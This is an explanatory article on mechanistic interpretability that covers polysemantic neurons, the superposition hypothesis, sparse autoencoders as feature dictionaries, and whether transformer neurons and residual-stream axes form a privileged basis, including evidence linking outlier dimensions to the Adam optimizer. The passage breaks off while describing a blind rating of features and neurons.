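# Polysemanticity and the privileged basis question in learned feature dictionaries

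## What are polysemantic neurons, and what is a feature dictionary?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds to several unrelated concepts, where a concept is anything a person could name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a trait. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons make mechanistic interpretability harder, because that field tries to explain trained networks by working out what their internal parts compute. To address this problem, researchers build a feature dictionary, a long list of directions in the network's internal activity that they hope will each stand for one concept. They record that activity and train a second, simpler network to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions from the list. It is still unclear how far dictionary entries correspond to single concepts, and whether neurons or dictionary entries are the network's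 own units.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. You can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

One such vector, the residual stream, runs through the model from input to output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it as a shared memory: each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to what is already there. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token separately. An MLP block multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix of learned weights, which usually gives a longer vector, and applies a simple function, called the nonlinearity, to each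 number in it. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one number in the longer vector, read just after the nonlinearity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 128 numbers in its residual stream and 512 neurons in its MLP block.

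One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known example is an older one from InceptionV1, an image classifier, where neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used images optimised to make the neuron fire. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Dreyer and colleagues, cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), found a neuron in another image classifier, ResNet50, that fires strongly on lipstick and on wild boars. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron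 with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine individually.

Some neurons only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) observes that earlier work had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that fires on river banks and on savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank". A neuron may also track a single concept that the observer doesn't know. For example, entropy rises both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, but a neuron that responds to both would puzzle someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

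### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out in detail. They assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, so that when several concepts are present the activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions:

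h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of concept i and xᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. The dot product of h with wᵢ gives a reading of concept i. If all the directions are perpendicular, the other concepts contribute nothing to this reading. An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m, for any fixed tolerance. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than m concepts. It causes interference, which means that the reading for one concept also includes a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

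Whether the cost is worth paying depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each concept is present. Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to see why. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-pointed star:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. We can store some combinations, read them back, and apply ReLU to the readings.

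| Concepts present | Stored vector | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the recovery is exact, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two present, the right concepts come back at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method can tell the result from an empty input. If each concept independently appears on 1 token in 100, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000, so adding the third concept rarely causes errors. If each appears on every second token on average, two or more coincide half the time and the scheme is useless. In this example, concept 1 pushes the first coordinate up and concepts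 2 and 3 push it down, so that coordinate is a mixture of all three.

Elhage and colleagues checked that training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list x of synthetic concepts into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the concept directions and b is a learned offset. With two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance that were always present, the trained network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five concepts were equally important and each was present 5 per cent of the time, the network stored them all as the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more concepts than there are dimensions never improves the reconstruction.

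In the smallest case, two on-or-off concepts share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. Storing one and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both gives an error only when both are present, and Shi and colleagues give the expected squared error as 2p², which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half.

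Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its dimensions when some concepts matter more than others. They define the capacity of a concept as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A concept at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Each concept in the 120-degree example has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, so the three capacities add up to the two dimensions available. In their model, a single layer that squares its inputs, the best division of capacity gives the most important concepts a whole dimension each and the least important none, while those in between share dimensions. Concepts share dimensions only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution (a kurtosis above 3), which sparse values typically do.

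It is less clear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as likely to generalise, but treats the generality of the pentagons and other exact shapes as much less certain.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about which inputs make a neuron fire. Superposition, a hypothesis about directions, is one of several possible explanations for it.

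In the simplest case, polysemanticity arises without crowding. If two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a space of two neurons, each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and the requirement that some decoder can read the concepts back, without reference to neuron responses. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and presents polysemanticity in general as a consequence of such changes of coordinates. That seems too strong for MLP neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors concept directions that line up with individual neurons. This makes the neurons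 a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out. The paper acknowledges that this has some effect.

Neurons can also be polysemantic because of the computation a layer performs. For example, a layer that has to multiply x and y can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varies x and y one at a time will find that these neurons respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

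Some concepts may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional planes of activation space. Replacing the contents of those planes changed models' answers on two simple tasks. Any single axis across a circle of days responds to several days at once. Whether the circles show inherently two-dimensional concepts is contested, because one-dimensional concepts that tend to occur together can also form a circle when a layer compresses them.

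A code might even contain no discrete concepts. For example, a network could memorise a thousand names by numbering them and writing each number in binary across ten neurons. Each neuron would fire for roughly half the names, which would have nothing in common except one binary digit of their numbers. Theorists have constructed similar networks to prove what small networks can represent, but these tend to need extremely large or small weights, so ordinary training probably doesn't produce them.

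Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Before training, a network's weights are random, and two concepts may by chance start out closest to the same neuron. Training with noise, or with a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep both concepts on that neuron. They offer this as an addition to the superposition account. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, noise during training, such as randomly switching off units, may also lead a network to store information redundantly and leave its neurons polysemantic as a side effect.

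The training objective can also favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemanticity by training networks in which only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result using a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, A to D, each of which determines the next token.

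- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
- If it fires on A and on B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron wins.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Gurnee and colleagues found suggestive evidence for superposition in the early layers of the Pythia language models. Some neurons there respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences, and for one compound, the sum of three such neurons picked it out almost perfectly. Overlapping directions would produce that pattern, but it does not establish that the layer holds more concepts than neurons, which the study did not try to count. The cause affects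 which method is suitable. If the directions were only rotated, a method that returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions could in principle find them, but superposition calls for a method that can return more.

### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way to learn such a list. An SAE takes an activation vector x, from the MLP neurons or from the residual stream, and computes two things:

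f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrix E is the encoder. It has one row for each SAE feature, and that row, together with the feature's offset in b, determines when the feature fires and how strongly. The vector f holds the resulting values, most of them zero. The matrix D is the decoder. Each of its columns is one feature's direction, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant vector c. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for what a network represents, which we call a concept here. An SAE feature is a learned unit that may or may not match a concept.

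The 120-degree example already contains a small SAE. Use w₁, w₂ and w₃ both as the rows of E and as the columns of D, set the offsets to zero, and the SAE reconstructs every vector that holds a single concept. The difference in practice is that nobody knows the directions beforehand. Training has to find them, by minimising a loss averaged over a very large collection of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

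The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. It gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, regardless of how the network uses that variation. As a result, much of the dictionary can go to directions that have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE trained on squared error that used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, even though removing that direction barely changed the output. An SAE whose training also took account of effects on later layers and on the output used two features for it.

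The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It shrinks feature values and sets many of them to zero. Suppose a single feature would best improve the reconstruction by taking the value t. The loss is then (t − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is t − λ/2, or zero if t is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak contributions and makes the remaining ones too small by λ/2. The columns of D must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the feature values.

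Later designs separate whether a feature is active from how large its value is. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the designer sets the L0 (the average number of active features per token) directly by choosing k. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

An SAE trains only on activation vectors, without the text or any labels, and none of these losses refers to concepts or meaning. Expecting the sparse directions to be nameable is therefore a bet on how networks store information. Bricken and colleagues judged their features easier to interpret than the model's neurons, but they could not find an easily measured number that satisfied them as a sign that an SAE was working.

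A dictionary is also not a basis, although authors often call it an "overcomplete basis". In a basis, every vector can be written as a weighted sum in exactly one way. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions for their 512 neurons and concentrated on one with 4,096. If those directions span the space, there are 3,584 independent ways to change the feature values without changing the sum. In the small example, the three directions add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) can be written as w₁, as 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, or as 3w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃. All three sums have the same reconstruction error, but their penalties are λ, 4λ and 7λ, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them.

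Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. An SAE's encoder approximates it with one matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to slower, more powerful solvers partly because it scales to billions of vectors, and partly because a stronger solver might extract concepts that the network itself cannot extract from its activations.

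## When do a network's own coordinates carry special meaning?

The architecture or training singles out the axes of a privileged basis, so there is reason to expect concepts to line up with them. Where no basis is privileged, the individual numbers in an activation vector depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, much as a town's map coordinates depend on where someone drew the grid, so there is little point in asking what any one number stands for. In principle, a transformer's MLP neurons have a privileged basis and its residual stream does not, but the distinction is less clear in trained networks.

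### The rotation argument

Suppose a layer reads the residual-stream vector h by multiplying it by a matrix A, computes some result u, and writes it back through a matrix B, so that the stream becomes h + Bu. Choose any rotation R, and let Rᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Now replace h with Rh, A with ARᵀ, and B with RB. The layer reads

(ARᵀ)(Rh) = Ah

which is exactly what it read before. It then adds RBu to Rh, and the sum is R(h + Bu), the rotated version of the old result. If we change every matrix that touches the stream in this way, including those that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end, the network computes the same function with completely different numbers in its residual stream. So the function gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

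Most transformers also rescale the vector before a layer reads it, but the argument still holds for RMSNorm, a common method. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. It usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, but we can absorb those numbers into the matrix that follows. *ARO* (2026) therefore treats the rotation as an exact symmetry of the whole transformer, as long as the same R applies at every layer.

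*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry to make language models easier to compress. It rotates a trained model to spread out unusually large values, which make it hard to store the model's numbers in only 4 bits each. The rotation itself does not change the output. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model kept 99 per cent of its performance on tasks given without examples.

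Inside an MLP block the argument fails, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with the values (1, −1).

- ReLU applied directly gives (1, 0).
- If we first rotate the vector 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).
- If we rotate it 45 degrees clockwise instead, it becomes (0, −√2). ReLU turns this into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0).

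ReLU gives three different results for the same vector, depending on the axes along which it acts. If we adjust the next matrix to compensate, we can reorder the neurons or multiply one by a positive number, but we cannot rotate them freely. The neurons are therefore privileged in principle, and we have a reason to expect concepts to line up with them, though we cannot tell from the algebra whether they do.

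### Early tests in image classifiers

Researchers disagreed about whether a network's own coordinates carry special meaning before anyone applied the argument to transformers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that produced the highest values in single units of image classifiers. They then found the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot products with random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, a larger classifier, the top photographs for units and for random directions also looked coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lay in the space as a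 whole.

This test was weak because it relied on people looking at only the few images with the highest values along each direction. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis does not explain behaviour on other inputs. Several of their rows consist almost entirely of one digit, and any direction that happens to favour twos will produce a coherent row of twos.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual judgement with a count of how many different concepts had a matching unit. To find matches, they used images in which people had labelled regions by object, part, material, texture and colour, and compared where each unit was active with where each labelled concept appeared. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If the natural axes were arbitrary, the rotation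 would change which concepts had a match but not how many.

Rotating a layer's axes reduced the number of matched concepts by 80 per cent. The number fell gradually as the axes moved further from their original position, although the rotation did not affect how well the layer could distinguish images. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

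If the nonlinearity makes these axes special, removing it should remove the effect. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a test of this. In an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as before. It did not reduce the number in a modified ResNet-50 or in another network, ConvNeXt, both of which had no activation function at the point of measurement. These two networks also had far fewer interpretable units, with or without rotation. This is good evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity tends to align concepts with individual units.

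### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so no coordinate there should stand out. A concept with a random direction would put roughly 1/√d of its strength into each of d coordinates, or about 3 per cent when d is 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these extreme values fall on single coordinates.

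In a 200-million-parameter language model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its value went above 6 or below −6 at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token, treat the d coordinates h₁, h₂, … as samples with mean μ, and compute

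kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − μ)²]²

The final figure is the kurtosis averaged over many tokens, and it should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector. A concept with a random direction therefore adds normally distributed amounts to the coordinates. Sums of independent normal variables are also normal, so the coordinates of the activation vector should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

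A single large value is enough to raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A kurtosis well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the strengths of the concepts might themselves follow a normal distribution.

In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same vectors, kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. The large values were therefore tied to the original axes, and the researchers tested two possible causes.

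LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, was one possible cause. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. A model trained without the mean subtraction, and with one learned scale for the whole vector, performed as well as the original. The tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

The other was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better by keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated the trained model with the modified normalisation, adjusting every matrix to match. The loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

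Precision might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every read from the stream and every write to it passed through the same rotation or its inverse, so all the layers computed in one set of axes and communicated through another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes. Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

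However, the shared-rotation model still had outliers. Its tails were about as heavy as the baseline's when measured along the axes its layers computed in. Measured the same way, the independent-rotations model had only slight tails, mostly in early layers. So the outliers come from the computation inside the layers and grow large only when many layers use the same axes, and such models can work without them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the alternatives they could think of and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimizer that had trained the models, though they allowed that some unidentified mechanism might contribute.

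### How Adam singles out axes

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient.

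The direction of Adam's step depends on the axes. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along (3, 1), and takes the same step if we rotate the axes, compute the step and rotate back. Adam's first step is along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (√2, 2√2), so Adam again moves along (1, 1), but rotating that step back gives the direction (1, 0). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to the squaring of individual gradient entries, since squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Adam's steps remain equivalent if we reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

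Singh also shows the effect inside attention, where a head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the scores unchanged. He trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but one had rotated copies of the other's query and key matrices. Under Adam, the two models diverged on the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. Under gradient descent, they matched to within numerical noise throughout training.

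These results explain how Adam could make coordinates special, but not why a few dozen of them grow so large. Showing that Adam is responsible requires changing the optimizer.

### Training without coordinate-by-coordinate steps

In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis climbs past 100 under Adam but stays near the value for a normal distribution under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which has no preferred axes. However, SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

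In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of comparisons on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with fixed random matrices, carries out Adam's averaging and division in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. OrthoAdam trains about as fast as Adam, so comparing the two separates the effect of the axes from that of slow training. They also varied the normalisation, which had either one learned scale or a separate scale for each coordinate, and the softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights. The softmax was either the ordinary one, whose weights must sum to 1, or a modified one that lets a head attend to almost nothing.

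| Optimizer | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale | modified | 140 |
| RMSProp (divides by √v, like Adam) | one scale | modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one scale | modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one scale | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | ordinary | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | scale per coordinate | modified | 381 |
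| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188 |

The upper half of the table is evidence that Adam causes the outliers. With everything else fixed, doing Adam's arithmetic in random axes reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3. The lower half shows that Adam is not the only possible cause, since the outliers returned when the architecture included ordinary softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate. In longer runs at the same size, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax gave a kurtosis of 446 on the first token and 20 on the others. Much of the effect of ordinary softmax is therefore on the first token, which heads tend to attend to when they have nothing useful to compute.

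This also qualifies the earlier test of LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues found outliers without LayerNorm's per-coordinate operations, so those operations are not necessary. The operations can still be sufficient, since Kaul and colleagues found outliers with LayerNorm and without Adam's usual axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), which tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, found that large step sizes set separately for each weight were crucial, but that normalisation layers also mattered.

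In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a practical remedy on a larger, 1.4-billion-parameter model. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon factors the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths, and takes approximately UVᵀ as its step. This gives all the directions equal strength, and rotating the gradient rotates the step in the same way.

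They reported excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. After training on 100 billion tokens, it was 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon. It was 1,575 when Muon trained everything except the embeddings, the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, which stayed with Adam. Their full recipe also kept Adam for the embeddings, but it used a single scale in each normalisation layer and added learned matrices next to the embeddings that could spread large values over many coordinates. This lowered excess kurtosis to 0.04, compared with 67 with only the single scale and 703 with only the added matrices. The full recipe also kept a model free of outliers through a run of one trillion tokens.

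At full precision, the model without outliers averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, and the Adam model averaged 41.5. Together with the results for rotated models and OrthoAdam, this makes it likely that outlier dimensions are a side effect of training and that models do not need them.

Adam may still benefit from the axes in which engineers store the weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse when Adam worked in a rotated parameter space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found almost no such degradation for a ResNet-50, and found that in transformers the attention matrices that compute values, the information a head passes on, were the most sensitive to rotation. The GPT-2 experiment shuffled and rotated the whole list of weights,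 mixing weights from different neurons and layers. Rotating only the residual stream is a much milder change, so Adam may benefit from some of the weights' axes without benefiting from the residual stream's axes.

### Three senses of "privileged"

The word "privileged" now covers three properties that can occur separately.

Axes can be privileged in three ways. The architecture privileges them if rotating them changes the network's function even when we adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, as with MLP neurons. Axes are privileged statistically if activations look different along them than along random directions, as is often true of residual-stream coordinates after training with Adam. Finally, the model's computation may make special use of certain directions, so that disturbing them has effects that an equal disturbance elsewhere does not.

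This third property belongs to directions, regardless of the coordinates used to describe them. Suppose a later layer depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and the weights together, that direction moves off its old axis, but the layer still depends on it. An outlier dimension could therefore be important to the computation even if its alignment with a single coordinate is an accident of training.

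It is less clear whether outlier dimensions play such a role. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates hold large values whatever the input, and suggested that they correspond to nothing meaningful in the text. *TWEO* (2026) similarly describes extreme outliers as artefacts of training that do not depend on the data. A value that never changes cannot distinguish one topic from another, though it can still be useful, for instance as a constant that later layers add or subtract. One proposal was that outliers help attention heads do nothing by sending their attention to the first token, but Park and colleagues found that heads still did this in the model without outliers.

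In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) looked for privilege in the third sense without starting from coordinates. At each layer, he removed the direction associated with the token the model was about to predict, then ranked the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them across prompts. In ten models, he then scrambled groups of these directions throughout generation by applying a fixed random rotation within each group.

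When Guda scrambled the group of directions with the most variation, the text first differed from the original after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 tokens for the next group and 22.9 for a control group of 12 random directions. He argues that this ordering should count as privileged because it predicts when and how the output changes. But rotating directions that carry more variation also moves the activation vector further, so the size of the disturbance may explain part of the difference. Guda also says the random control is not entirely clean. His result and related work on a narrow "workspace" in the middle layers both concern groups of directions, and neither gives single coordinates a special role.

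*Bag of Dims*, by Nalagatla, makes the stronger claim that concepts can be read from the residual stream's own axes without training a dictionary. Nalagatla ran each token in the vocabulary through a language model separately and kept only the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or professions, he took 50 example tokens and picked the coordinates whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. He then scored every other token by the share of those coordinates where its sign matched the category's usual sign.

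Across four language models, these scores separated members from non-members with an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.) Nalagatla also reversed the signs of a category's coordinates near the output while the models were running. This lowered the scores the models gave to words in the category, while reversing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. The scores dropped only when he reversed more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates.

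These findings show that the signs contain a lot of information, but they are much weaker evidence that the axes are privileged, because signs would contain similar information in random axes. Two vectors separated by an angle of θ degrees have the same sign on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of random axes, on average. Even vectors 80 degrees apart agree on about 56 per cent of them, while unrelated vectors would rarely agree on more than 52 per cent with 2,560 axes, the number in one of Nalagatla's models. Counting matching signs therefore roughly measures the angle between vectors. If the vectors for tokens from one category point in broadly similar directions, they will share many signs in almost any axes.

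The intervention has a similar explanation, since reversing hundreds of coordinates that agree with a category's pattern reverses much of the vector's component along that category's direction. The decisive test would be to repeat the procedure after a random rotation, as Bau and colleagues did, and see whether it works less well. Nalagatla's comparisons with untrained models and randomly chosen categories test instead whether training put the information there. Nalagatla claims only that the standard axes are good enough for reading concepts, not that they are unique or the best possible.

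If we rotate residual-stream activations, we can rotate the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to match, and every feature value and the loss stay the same. An SAE can therefore find the same directions whichever axes the stream uses. The SAE's architecture does privilege its own features, because the nonlinearity and the sparsity penalty act on each one separately, but this does not make them the units in which the original network computes.

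### Why a privileged axis can still mix concepts

None of the three properties guarantees that an axis stands for a single concept. *Network Dissection* counts units that match a labelled concept, but a matching unit may also respond to other things, including things missing from the list of labels. The architecture privileges the axis of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because the neuron sits directly after a ReLU. An outlier dimension may be statistically extreme without standing for any concept.

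Part of the reason is superposition, since a layer with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own axis. Although the nonlinearity favours concepts that line up with neurons, it also makes it easier for the network to share neurons among concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that nonlinearities let a network handle the interference between overlapping directions, as ReLU did in the earlier 120-degree example.

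A privileged basis makes polysemanticity more puzzling. If a coordinate of an unprivileged space responds to both cats and cars, we most likely chose unhelpful axes, and a rotation might separate the two. When an MLP neuron responds to both, the network applies its nonlinearity to the mixture. Describing the layer in other axes may make the concepts easier to read, but any account of how the layer computes still has to include the mixed neuron, which is one reason some researchers continue to study circuits of neurons.

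## Are learned features cleaner than neurons?

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns usually respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do. But when researchers count how many units a model needs for a particular task, the number of neurons can be about as small as the number of features. Both results can hold because a neuron may be important for one task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere.

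### The founding studies

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemanticity by limiting how many neurons could be active at once. They gave up because a language model can still reduce its loss by using one neuron to represent two concepts. That argument applies to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, because it falls when a model narrows down the possible next tokens, even if the model can't identify the right one. Under squared error, a network may do just as well with monosemantic units. SAEs train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues expected that they could use them to decompose a trained model without the same problem.

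The researchers examined four features in detail from the 4,096-feature dictionary for their one-layer transformer. These features respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). A simple program can recognise each kind of text, so the researchers could check the features against the program's results and not just their own impressions.

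Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature fires there. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the output of the program that detects Arabic script. The equivalent correlations were 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64, partly because the base64 program also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

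The Arabic feature also affects the model's output. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model write Arabic script instead. No single neuron does the same, since even the neuron whose activity best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, its dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature, so the feature is probably not an accident of one training run.

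Four hand-picked features are weak evidence about the typical one, so co-author Adam Jermyn rated a larger sample of units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only the text that activates them most, so the team divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the unit made more likely.

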